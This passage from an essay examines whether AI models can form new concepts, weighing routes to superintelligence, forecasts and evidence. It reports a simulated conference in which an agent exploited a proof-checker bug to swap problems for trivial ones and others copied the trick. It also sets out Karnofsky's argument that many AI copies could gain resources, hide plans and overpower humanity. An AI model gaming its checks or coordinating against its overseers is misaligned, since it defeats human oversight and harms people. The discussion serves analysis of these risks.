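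Originality has changed the least. In TasteVal, no more than one in 30 of any model's solutions altered the structure of a known part before GPT-5.6 Sol. Such solutions have since become more common, but no generation of models has invented a part of its own. Models have become much quicker at reaching an expert's result. The best multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 in 2023 to 2.3 for Opus 5.5, and since December 2025 it has doubled about every three months. Models have improved only gradually at going beyond an expert's result, with the quality of their final solutions doubling about every 15 months and showing no sign of speeding up.

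The shadow evaluations don't cover the newest models. Kirgis and colleagues could not use Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to repeat the experiment with stronger models and more papers.

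## Could superintelligence arrive even if individual models stay limited?

If the gap in originality is real and lasting, no model of today's kind will ever change a field's concepts as Kekulé did. The scaling claim would then be false, at least for a single model. But an ASI could instead be a million models working together, or a new kind of system that today's models helped to design.

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which developers can pursue at the same time. How much limited novelty matters depends on the route, and on whether today's models can't form new concepts at all or just do so very rarely.

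| Route | If models never form new concepts | If they form them very rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling: bigger models, more data and computation | Blocked | Slowed |
| New paradigms: a different kind of system | Untouched, if people can find it | Untouched |
| Groups: huge numbers of agents working together | Blocked on problems that need a new concept | Slowed, mainly by the work of judging ideas |
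| Recursive self-improvement: AI that helps build better AI, which then helps more | Blocked if the missing design needs a new concept | Slowed |

Limited novelty hurts scaling the most. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but containing only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or universal gravitation. They are probably right, but nobody alive before Newton could have done it either. People took more than two centuries to get there, adding one concept at a time and testing it against nature. The example makes it doubtful that size alone is enough, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't take the same steps one by one.

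### A million copies

Developers can also use extra computation to run more copies of a model instead of building a bigger one. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows roughly tenfold each year, with cheaper chips multiplying it by 1.5, higher spending by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3. So even if models stopped getting smarter, developers could run many more of them each year. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each far faster than a person, would fall short of superintelligence.

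Their standard for ASI is a group of 50,000 experts working for ten years, which adds up to 500,000 years of work. A million copies of a model working at ten times human speed do ten million years of work every year, so they match the experts' total in about 18 days.

The comparison assumes that a year of one mind's work is as good as a year of another's. Genewein and colleagues set AGI at the level of the median person, but a million people of ordinary mathematical ability would not have proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The model being copied would have to be as good as an expert. Current models match experts at some kinds of research and fall well short of them at others.

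Some work also has to happen in order. If a share *s* of a project consists of steps that each wait for the one before, N copies finish it faster than one copy by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 10% of the work must be done in sequence (s = 10%), a million copies would finish it less than ten times as fast as one copy. Making each copy faster still helps if that sequential work is thinking rather than waiting for an experiment.

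Groups of model copies have nevertheless achieved a lot when the work can be split up easily and a checker can test the result. The best example is OpenAI's 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem.

### When every copy has the same blind spot

Human groups do better than individuals partly because their members know different things. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much a group of near-identical language models can gain in the same way. They observe that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, with one general model given different instructions, and that most of the benefit comes from working in parallel.

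Suppose *n* copies each estimate how promising an idea is, and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. Averaging their estimates is then only as good as averaging the estimates of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. If ρ is 0.2, ten copies are worth about 3.6 judges, and a million copies are worth 5.

Real copies of a model share errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) used 250 games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, to test how often three copies of a model were all wrong about the same teammate. Most of the overlap arose because some cases were hard for every copy. This shared difficulty alone predicted joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as chance would. For example, if each copy were wrong 20% of the time, three independent copies would all be wrong in 0.8% of cases, and a fivefold increase would raise that to 4%. The remaining overlap was specific to each model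 and was larger in more accurate models. Two small models had none, while Claude Opus 5.5 had joint errors 1.66 times as often as case difficulty could explain.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) cites overlapping training data and similar training methods as reasons why different models resemble one another.

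Letting agents talk to each other can both help and hurt. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that groups of agents writing software cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half, but that several kinds of flaw became more common from one round to the next. After a panel of AI reviewers had approved the code, the panel missed flaws that the writing agent later put back in. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) found that groups became more extreme during discussion instead of compromising, and that in 53 runs every agent with an opinion ended up on the same side.

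Shared errors matter much less when a checker can reject them. The proof checker Lean rejects a false proof no matter how many agents believe it. Developers can also make copies differ on purpose. D'Ambrosio and colleagues got more original ideas from models they had made ignorant of a subject. Wen and colleagues came closer to the ideas in future papers by choosing among three models at random. Human fields have shared blind spots too, as when most mathematicians believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

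New concepts are the hardest case for groups of models. If a model proposes a particular concept once in a billion attempts, a million copies making a thousand proposals each per day would produce it about once a day, along with about a billion other proposals, far too many for human experts to judge. The copies would have to judge the proposals themselves, and a model that almost never proposes an idea may also fail to recognize its value. If the model has no chance of proposing the concept, adding copies doesn't help.

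Genewein and colleagues suggest that the abstraction barrier might keep each system near human level while groups of systems still reach ASI. This could be true for most tasks. But an ASI has to outperform a whole research field, and fields sometimes need new concepts. A group that never formed any might be far better than people at most of science and still fail at problems like those Einstein solved by forming new concepts.

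### Waiting for a different kind of system

A limit on today's models wouldn't apply to a system built on other principles. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who works on the safety of AI that would learn as a brain does, expects superintelligence to come from such a system. He thinks language models will never reach it, even if developers add reinforcement learning, other kinds of data or agent software.

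Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Like Deutsch, he points to how little separates us from chimpanzees, and he adds that the brain's whole design has to fit in a fairly small genome. Yet people with that one design invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found and that language models lack. He guesses that a system with this core could train from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card. Once it did anything impressive, he thinks, researchers might need between 0 and 30 person-years of further work to reach ASI. He guesses this will happen in "probably 5–25 years".

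The genome suggests that a compact design exists, but it is weak evidence about how hard that design is to find, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years and countless animals. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader doubted that a much better paradigm would turn up within ten years if language models fell short, because neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's central algorithm without success. Another replied that computing had only recently become cheap enough. This second reader roughly estimated that a training run with as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later, which would let many more people afford to experiment.

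Byrnes states his view that language models can't reach ASI in that essay without defending it. He gives one reason in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). A person who studies a subject for years keeps changing, and Byrnes doubts that a network with fixed weights can learn to do the same by imitating people, however much text it can process at once. He grants that a separate program might collect data and retrain the weights in a loop. He leaves open whether such a system would work, but the learning would then come from the program and not from imitation. This is an argument against the scaling claim but not against the extension claim, which allows additions such as retraining loops.

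To explain how a simple idea could stay hidden from a well-funded field, Byrnes pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had solved despite a million-dollar prize. Seventeen months later, in November 2026, Alpöge proved the full hypothesis with Claude's help. The proof counts against Byrnes's prediction that language models would help find the next paradigm only in the way that existing research software does. It isn't decisive, because Alpöge, an expert, chose the approach, and Lean could check the result, whereas no program can check whether someone has found the core of intelligence.

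The blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that needing a new paradigm wouldn't buy much time. It relies on a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. If something has lasted T years, and we have no reason to think we are near its beginning or its end, the chance that it ends within the next *t* years is

t / (T + t)

This probability is 25% when t is a third of T. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is nine years old, so there is a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Modern deep learning is sixteen years old, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within about five. The post adds that the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT mostly because developers had to scale it up, and that the computers for the next design already exist.

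The rule is only as reliable as the choice of T. If ASI needs an advance as basic as the neural network, which dates from the 1950s, the rule puts the 25% point more than twenty years away. The rule also can't be used to predict whether the next big advance would remove the limit. The argument does refute the inference from "we need a new paradigm" to "we have decades", which was the post's only aim.

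Byrnes reckons that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to ASI. Dan Williams's *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) describes an outlook that many of them share, in which AI will probably automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, this will quickly lead to systems far beyond the most capable people, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Someone can hold this view and still think that language models have lasting limits. The forum post *beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), for instance, predicts that transformers won't transform the world themselves but will speed up the search for the design that does.

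### Can limited models find the design that removes the limit?

Superintelligence might still arrive if individual models stay limited, because most AI research is ordinary work. Genewein and colleagues say that algorithms have become more efficient largely through many small changes, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. In TasteVal, neither the models nor the human experts invented a new component, but the best model still got results faster than the experts. A system that can only recombine existing ideas could therefore automate much of AI research.

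Even the transformer was in large part a recombination. Researchers had already added attention, the mechanism that lets a network weigh the relevance of each word to every other, to networks that read text in order. The 2017 design kept attention and dropped the reading in order. Like Kekulé, its inventors gave up a constraint, but their change was easy to test because anyone could train the new network and measure how well it translated. If the next paradigm is another step of this kind, many limited agents might find it by trying combinations and removing parts.

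If the next paradigm needs an idea that the existing parts don't suggest, the argument becomes circular, because the models would need the missing ability to discover how to get it. One reader of Byrnes's essay similarly argued that language models would presumably have to reach the level of human researchers before they could invent something better. But human researchers could also look for the idea themselves, and they would have more time and more experimental results if AI did the routine work.

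Genewein and colleagues also describe ways for AI to improve without a new design. A model can produce better training data for its successor, as AlphaZero's search did for its network, and groups of agents can specialise and use the resources this frees to grow. Better data might make rare ideas more likely, but neither method clearly adds a missing ability.

Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on how much each improvement increases the research AI can do, compared with how much harder the next improvement is. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes twelve months, and each further doubling requires twice as much research as the one before. If every doubling also triples the amount of research AI does per month, the next takes eight months and the one after that a little over five. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into three years, though in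 practice some shortage would end the process long before that. If every doubling increases the monthly amount of research by only half, the next takes sixteen months and the one after that about twenty-one, so progress slows down. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

Human contributions can be easy to overlook when measuring how much AI does alone. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that many AI discoveries began with a generic prompt with no expert knowledge of the problem, but that people may have supplied expertise before the prompt, by choosing the problem and training the model, and afterward, by verifying the answer. In one of its examples, Claude's earlier, partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician left the mathematical choices to the model.

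### What would slow things down

Ideas seem to get harder to find as a field matures. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The same research found that research effort across the US economy has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while its productivity has fallen 41-fold, according to "The Eternal Complement", an essay by Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski that appears in Chinese in 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI员工长文*.

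Genewein and colleagues think this may be only a minor obstacle once AI can do research. An 18-fold increase in the number of researchers over about four decades is roughly 7% a year. If effective computing power grew tenfold each year, developers could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. A company that moved computers from other work could do it in hours. The argument depends on 18 times as many copies doing 18 times as much useful research, which is doubtful because the copies would share blind spots.

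The speed of experiments is a harder problem to overcome. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for cells to grow or machines to run, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the project's speed. Asirvatham and Mokski imagine a superintelligence that designs a century of experiments in an afternoon and then waits a century for the results. They also describe a more hopeful possibility, in which better reasoning and simulation identify the few experiments worth doing. They offer Einstein's work on relativity as a model for this possibility and drug trials for the slower one.

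AI research lies between the two. Its experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but testing a new design at full scale can still take months and be very expensive. Genewein and colleagues note that the advantages of a new paradigm may appear only at a large scale, which makes it expensive to recognise. If Byrnes is right that the next paradigm needs very little computation, this obstacle mostly disappears.

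The loop also needs trustworthy evaluation, because an improving system gets better at scoring well on whatever its developers measure, including by exploiting flaws in the measurement. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which researchers asked a group of agents to prove harder and harder conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

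Developers have no measure of concept formation, not even a faulty one. They can score a new design on predicting text or solving mathematics, but today's designs already do well at both. A network that forms concepts better might score worse at first, and the loop would discard it. Of all the frictions, this one seems to bear most directly on novelty, because it would remain even with unlimited computation.

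### The "normal technology" view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any of this would change the world suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two computer scientists compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that benefits and harms come from using AI, not from developing it, and that many steps separate development from use. Many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, in laws, institutions and how quickly organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this would hold even if AI learned to improve itself.

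Narayanan (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI research, in a comment on a chart in which Anthropic tracks how much of its own work AI does. He argues that automating tasks is not the same as making faster progress, and that neither amounts to an intelligence explosion. Programmers in many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, he says, but they ship products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, while people keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise. He also thinks that AI will help individual researchers produce more but slow their field down, because researchers who all consult the same few models will come to have the same ideas.

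Narayanan's argument doesn't depend on AI lacking creativity, and he sets aside the weaknesses found in the shadow evaluations because developers might fix them soon. His argument is strongest for drug approval or government, where outsiders control the pace. It is weaker for AI research inside a company, because the company can remove the human steps whenever it thinks the systems are good enough.

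Narayanan seems to see this as the weak spot too. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, a more cautious position than in the previous year's guide. He still denied that any lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In his comment on Anthropic's chart, he calls a fully closed loop the point where human control could break down, and a better target for regulation than superintelligence itself.

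### Does danger require new concepts?

Holden Karnofsky (2022) argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could be powerful enough to overthrow humanity without being any cleverer than people. He leaves aside why AI systems would want to do this and asks what would happen if they did. Much writing on AI safety assumes a machine that can outthink humanity, but if Karnofsky is right, a lasting limit on novelty might not remove the danger.

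Karnofsky's argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Using a 2020 framework for forecasting AI, he calculates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year, which would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, buy more computers and improve their own efficiency until they numbered in the billions. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation over the internet. His argument doesn't assume a scientific breakthrough at any point.

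Recent results support the premise that AI can achieve a lot with known skills. Genewein and colleagues' list of current AI achievements includes finding and confirming nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that would let an ordinary user gain extra privileges. Each flaw was new, but flaws of this type have been familiar for decades, so finding them is exploration in Boden's sense. A malicious system could still do great damage with them.

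*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* argues that nobody knows how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers who arrive within a year, and that they may be useful only in certain kinds of work. They may also cost too much. OpenAI spent millions of dollars running 10,000 agents on a problem, and 300 million agents at the same price per agent would cost 30,000 times as much. But prices are falling quickly, and the post says that such large numbers aren't critical to Karnofsky's conclusion, which it calls plausible.

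A more serious objection is that the AIs may not act together against people. Companies and governments will have many systems, trained in different ways and for different purposes, and some will be monitoring the others. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power doesn't help if AIs in general have goals unlike ours and are willing to cooperate. That is true, but it assumes the cooperation that the objection questions. Hundreds of millions of agents would have to want compatible things and hide their plans, without any of them exposing the others. In the simulated conference, a much smaller group split over a bug in a proof checker, and some of its members tried to tell the organisers.

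Copies that share blind spots make a poor research community, but they also share goals, so a fault in one is likely to be in all of them. A more uniform population gains less intelligence from its size but can act together more easily. The boycott is mild evidence that today's agents don't automatically side with each other, though agents that behave well in a simulation may not do so when more is at stake.

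Novelty still affects which dangers are likely. The older argument for AI takeover, which Karnofsky credits to Bostrom, includes weapons and strategies that people haven't imagined, and a system confined to existing concepts might not produce them. Defenders can also prepare for familiar attacks and use the same models to find flaws first. Noah Smith, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), suspects that the safety debate puts too much weight on whether runaway self-improvement is near. Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published on Smith's blog a month or two earlier, argues that such an explosion is not imminent.

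Byrnes concludes from the limits of language models that tens of thousands of people around the world would have enough computing power to train a superintelligent system. If he is right, governments could monitor every large data centre and still not notice one being trained.

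## Which evidence should change our minds, and by how much?

People still disagree about whether models can form new concepts, even though both sides have seen the same proofs, puzzles and rejected papers. This is partly because many of these results fit both views about equally well.

An observation favours one view over another only as far as the two views give it different probabilities. Call the views "can form concepts" and "recombination only". The rule from probability theory is

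odds after = odds before × P(observation | can form concepts) / P(observation | recombination only)

where each P is the probability of the observation if that view is true. Take someone who starts at even odds, which means a 50% belief in concept formation. The probabilities that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

If an AI proves a famous theorem by combining known ideas, as OpenAI's model did with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, someone who thinks AI can only recombine ideas shouldn't be very surprised. We might assign such a proof a probability of 0.5 if that view is right and 0.7 if AI can form new concepts. Someone who thought the two views equally likely would then favor concept formation by 1.4 to 1, raising its probability from 50% to 58%.

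Now suppose a model passes the Einstein test by deriving relativity from old data, with no later text leaked into its training. If models can only recombine, passing is very unlikely, with a probability of, say, 0.02. If they can form concepts, passing might still be hard, with a probability of, say, 0.4. Starting from even odds, the result raises the odds that models can form concepts to 20 to 1, or about 95%.

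The evidence from the two tests differs much less when a model fails than when it passes. With the same numbers, failing either test lowers belief from 50% to about 38%. This assumes the model is strong enough to have a real chance of passing. If a concept-forming model as small as GPT-1900 would pass only once in a thousand tries, its failure leaves belief at almost exactly 50%.

More proofs of the same type also add less evidence than the first one did, because the results aren't independent. Once a model has settled one famous problem by recombination, more such proofs are likely on either view. The hundreds of theorems that OpenAI released in October are therefore far weaker evidence than hundreds of independent results, just ten of which would bring belief to 97% if each multiplied the odds by 1.4.

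### Leaks, human help and selective reporting

A success is weaker evidence if something other than the model's ability could have produced it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an account of relativity was in the old training text and guaranteed a pass. The probability of passing is then 11.8% on the recombination view and 46% on the other view, so a pass raises belief in the other view to 80% instead of 95%.

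Leaks are hard to rule out when researchers write their drafts with AI tools. According to a post in *anaguma's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Tristan Buckmaster asked OpenAI's mathematicians whether their model had seen his team's sessions in Codex, the company's coding tool, where the team had been putting its Navier–Stokes drafts. OpenAI denied the allegations about its proof, but outsiders can't check. An auditor with access to the training data could. Testing the model on another problem, whose drafts had never left an offline computer, could rule out this kind of leak.

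When people help a model, it can be unclear whose idea the result was. According to a February roundup by Anthropic (2026), people identified a problem in particle physics, set up the framework and verified the answer, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 proposed a simple formula that they had not found. The formula is a real contribution, but the framework may have made it much easier to find. Researchers could measure how much the framework helped by giving the same model only the problem, with a non-expert running the session, and publishing the full log.

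Selective reporting can make a success nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose a model solves 2% of hard problems if it only recombines and 5% if it can form concepts. If it solves one problem chosen in advance, the probability that it can form concepts rises from 50% to 71%. But if a company tries 200 problems and announces only its successes, it will almost certainly have one to announce either way. Learning that the model solved at least one raises that probability only from 50% to 50.4%.

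In August OpenAI presented solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and said each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not report how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Publishing the list of problems beforehand and then reporting every failure would fix this.

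The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence in this respect, because no company picked it afterwards for turning out to be easy for AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, who says people had named it in advance as a warning sign more often than any other challenge. The proof could still be a combination of known ideas, though, in which case its factor is closer to 1.4 than to 20.

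### Five observations, ranked

The table ranks five things that might happen in the next five years. Each row starts from even odds, and the probabilities are again illustrative.

| Observation | Probability if recombination only | Probability if can form concepts | Belief if it happens | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts adopt concepts that came from AI | 0.03 | 0.4 | 93% | 38% |
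| AI succeeds at research without a checker | 0.15 | 0.5 | 77% | 37% |
| Skills transfer to subjects left out of training | 0.25 | 0.55 | 69% | 38% |
| AI keeps learning on the job | 0.4 | 0.6 | 60% | 40% |
| Progress stalls despite more computation | 0.5 | 0.3 | 38% | 58% |

Adoption ranks first because it would be the most surprising result if models could only recombine existing ideas. To count, the concept should first appear in an AI's output, and researchers with no tie to the developer should then use it on problems the AI never worked on. In one case that comes close, output from GPT-5.4 Pro suggested a way to study certain sets of whole numbers with Markov chains, which are random step-by-step processes. Mathematicians used it to prove two conjectures from 1966 and to give a short proof of a third. Markov chains are more than a century old, so this was a recombination, but it was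 fruitful and specialists seem to have overlooked it since 1935.

Failure would mean that specialists read AI proofs closely for several years and took nothing from them but the theorems. Silence alone wouldn't count as failure, because specialists may not have read the proofs. A month after OpenAI's October release, Karagila (2026) wrote in *Blog posts from 2026* that most mathematicians he had talked to were in no particular rush to read the papers, and that people were annoyed. Tao has also complained of an "excessive emphasis" on having AI solve open problems automatically. An apparent success could be false if a person supplied the concept in a prompt or an old paper used it under another name. Dated logs and a thorough literature search would expose most such cases.

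In research without a checker, AI would succeed if expert judges repeatedly rated its work as highly as good human work without knowing which was which. To conclude that it had failed, we would need about twenty rejections of work by the strongest available model, given ample time and money, whereas the shadow evaluations had two. A developer could fake success by submitting the best of a hundred papers, so the judges should set the questions and the number of papers beforehand and grade every paper.

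*Hurtling through 2026*, a list of one person's predictions, sets a demanding test of this kind for fiction. AI must turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text adventure with at least ten hours of play that the list's author considers as good as the game *Counterfeit Monkey*. When the author graded the predictions partway through the year, AI had clearly not managed it. The test's weakness is that the result depends on one person's taste.

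Forecasting real events avoids leaked answers, since the answers don't exist yet. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 points in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that AI judgement has improved, but it is little evidence about whether AI can form new concepts, because forecasters rarely need to.

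Transfer to new subjects ranks in the middle as evidence because a general talent for recombination would also produce it. To test for transfer, outsiders would pick a subject after the developer had declared what it trained on, then compare the model's results in that subject before and after training on everything else. The model would fail if its results didn't improve. The main way to fake success is to train on something very similar to the withheld subject, which outsiders could detect only with access to the full list of training tasks.

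Lasting learning is weak evidence that a system can have original ideas, since a person could get better at a job over the years without ever having one. It matters more to whether AI can reach superintelligence. A fair test would put a system to work in a laboratory for a year, then compare it with a fresh copy on tasks new to both. The system would fail if it did no better than the copy. The laboratory would need to log any changes staff made to the system's notes and any newer model the developer swapped in, since either could create a false success.

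The last row is the only observation that sceptics consider more likely than their opponents do, but it is easy to misread. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought it plausible that by August 2025 models would complete half of the software tasks that take a person eight hours. They did not, even though developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. But progress had still sped up, with the length of task that models could handle doubling about every 135 days, compared with a historical average of about 210. The famous proofs came within sixteen months.

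Progress would have stalled if several much larger models, built by the same recipe, were no more original than earlier ones. If originality kept rising with computation, the sceptics' prediction would have failed. Progress can appear to have stopped when models already score near 100% on the tests, or when companies keep their best models private. Training models on the test questions can hide a real stall. Outside testers could correct for these problems if they had access to unreleased models and used new questions.

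### Wyeth's claim and Demski's question

In 2025 Cole Wyeth, a writer on LessWrong, claimed that language models had "never done anything important". He wrote that they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". The alignment researcher Abram Demski asked readers for counterexamples. He offered a rumour that a chemist who was stuck on one step of a synthesis had got an explanation of the problem and a change that worked from a language model, and could not find the idea anywhere online.

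Wyeth predicted that no good example would turn up. He thought models could solve unfamiliar problems by standard methods but could not do novel research. Demski found it plausible, though not certain, that they could, because a model might combine scattered data into a picture of the world and then infer new facts from it. He cited an experiment in which a model trained only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones worked out that the city was Paris, though he admitted that people already knew the answer.

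Most of the examples that readers sent in were disputed. Google's AI co-scientist, for instance, produced five hypotheses about a puzzle in biology, and one matched a finding that a research team had verified but not published. One reader replied that someone who already knows the answer is likely to recognise it among enough guesses. Another reported that the team had published a related finding earlier and had given it to the system. Both are common ways for a system to appear more successful than it is, and both may have applied here.

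Wyeth also wrote down what would change his mind. He told one reader that proving any open conjecture would count, as long as nobody had constructed it for the purpose, and he gave "conceptual knowledge production" as the general standard. In 2025 these looked like roughly the same demand. By the end of 2026 AI had proved many such conjectures, but it was still unclear whether any of the proofs contained a new concept. Wyeth's claim was close to the truth as a description of early 2025. As a prediction that language models could not do novel research, it was wrong about what kind of work they could do as well as how fast they would improve, though his doubt about whether they can produce new concepts remains.

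Wyeth has since conceded a bet to a forum user named Daniel, adding that both of them had hoped Daniel would lose. Demski has less to retract, since he had claimed only that yes was a plausible answer. The proofs should make him far more confident in that answer, although they came mostly from systems with long training on checkable problems, and his argument was about what pretraining alone might supply.

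### Forecasts that missed

Most of the prominent sceptical forecasts that failed in 2026 were wrong about speed. Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. As late as July, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted that the hypothesis would be resolved in the 2040s. Just before the announcement, its forecast was 2035, although Mowshowitz notes that many users there don't update their forecasts. Claude itself gave a 0.05% chance that it would happen within a 40-day window and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

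Of these forecasts, the 10% one missed by the least. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single case can't refute the forecasters. But it is evidence against them, and it favors someone who had said 50% over them by a factor of 5. None of these forecasts implied that AI could never do it.

The mathematician Daniel Litt misjudged both how soon AI would do top-level mathematics and what its abilities would look like. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, that by 2030 no AI would write number theory papers on its own at the level of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. He stood to lose $750 or win $250, so the bet made sense only if he put Besiroglu's chances below 25%. He conceded in August 2026, before any AI had done it, because he expected it very soon. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt says he had imagined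 that an AI able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. But the models did excellent work in only "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". They still lacked many human skills, though their superhuman abilities made up for some of the gaps.

That error of kind supports both sides. Litt had overestimated how many human abilities a machine needs to do first-rate mathematics, which helps the case for superintelligence. But a first-rate paper also reveals less about the machine's other abilities than he had thought, and this helps the sceptics.

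In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Their answers were about the scaling claim, not the extension claim. The results of 2026 do not settle whether they were right, because developers did much more than scale up. They also added longer reinforcement learning, memory and thousands of agents working together, and the respondents may have disagreed about which of these counted as "current approaches".

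Some forecasts were low for reasons unrelated to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a question about when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. The question resolves as yes only if the Clay Institute declares the problem solved, which it can't do until two years after the solution is published. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the article, therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. By comparison, the median forecasts for 2030 were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the experts' median for 2040 as 60%.

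Under that rule, no proof from 2026 can count before late 2028, so anyone who gave a low probability for 2027 will probably score well despite the events of 2026. The prizes remain unclaimed, and OpenAI has said it will not seek one for its Navier–Stokes result, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Another forecasting question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires an AI "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed paper. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not qualify, however impressive Claude's contribution, because Alpöge chose the approach.

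Optimists have been wrong too. By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades public predictions, had settled five of the eleven it tracks. Only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. Geoffrey Hinton had wrongly predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code by 2025. Elon Musk had wrongly predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its one-in-five success rate doesn't show how often optimists are right.

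Amodei was mainly wrong about how soon AI would take over coding, since it now writes nearly all the code in many companies. Hinton was wrong more about what the job involves, because radiologists do a good deal besides reading scans. Musk's forecast still hasn't come true a year after its deadline, and it is too early to say which kind of error he made. On the other hand, Demis Hassabis said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and press reports suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. OpenAI, rather than his company, announced a solution about twenty months later, close to the date he gave.

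There is also no obvious group to trust instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

People can also change their minds too much after a surprise. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, prediction markets went from a 5% chance to a more than 50% chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. That jump is justified only if the week's news was about 19 times as likely if P versus NP will be resolved by then as if it won't. Mowshowitz calls the move an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

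### Have sceptics moved the goalposts?

Optimists complain that sceptics change the test every time AI passes it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked models for being unable to multiply numbers reliably. By mid-2025 the headline was gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and in November 2026 it was the Riemann hypothesis, yet the doubts about novelty continue. In the discussion of Demski's question, one reader said that any example of a novel insight can be argued against. Another warned that if people give humans all the credit for joint discoveries until AI can do the entire job, that ability will seem to arrive suddenly, even though they could have seen it coming.

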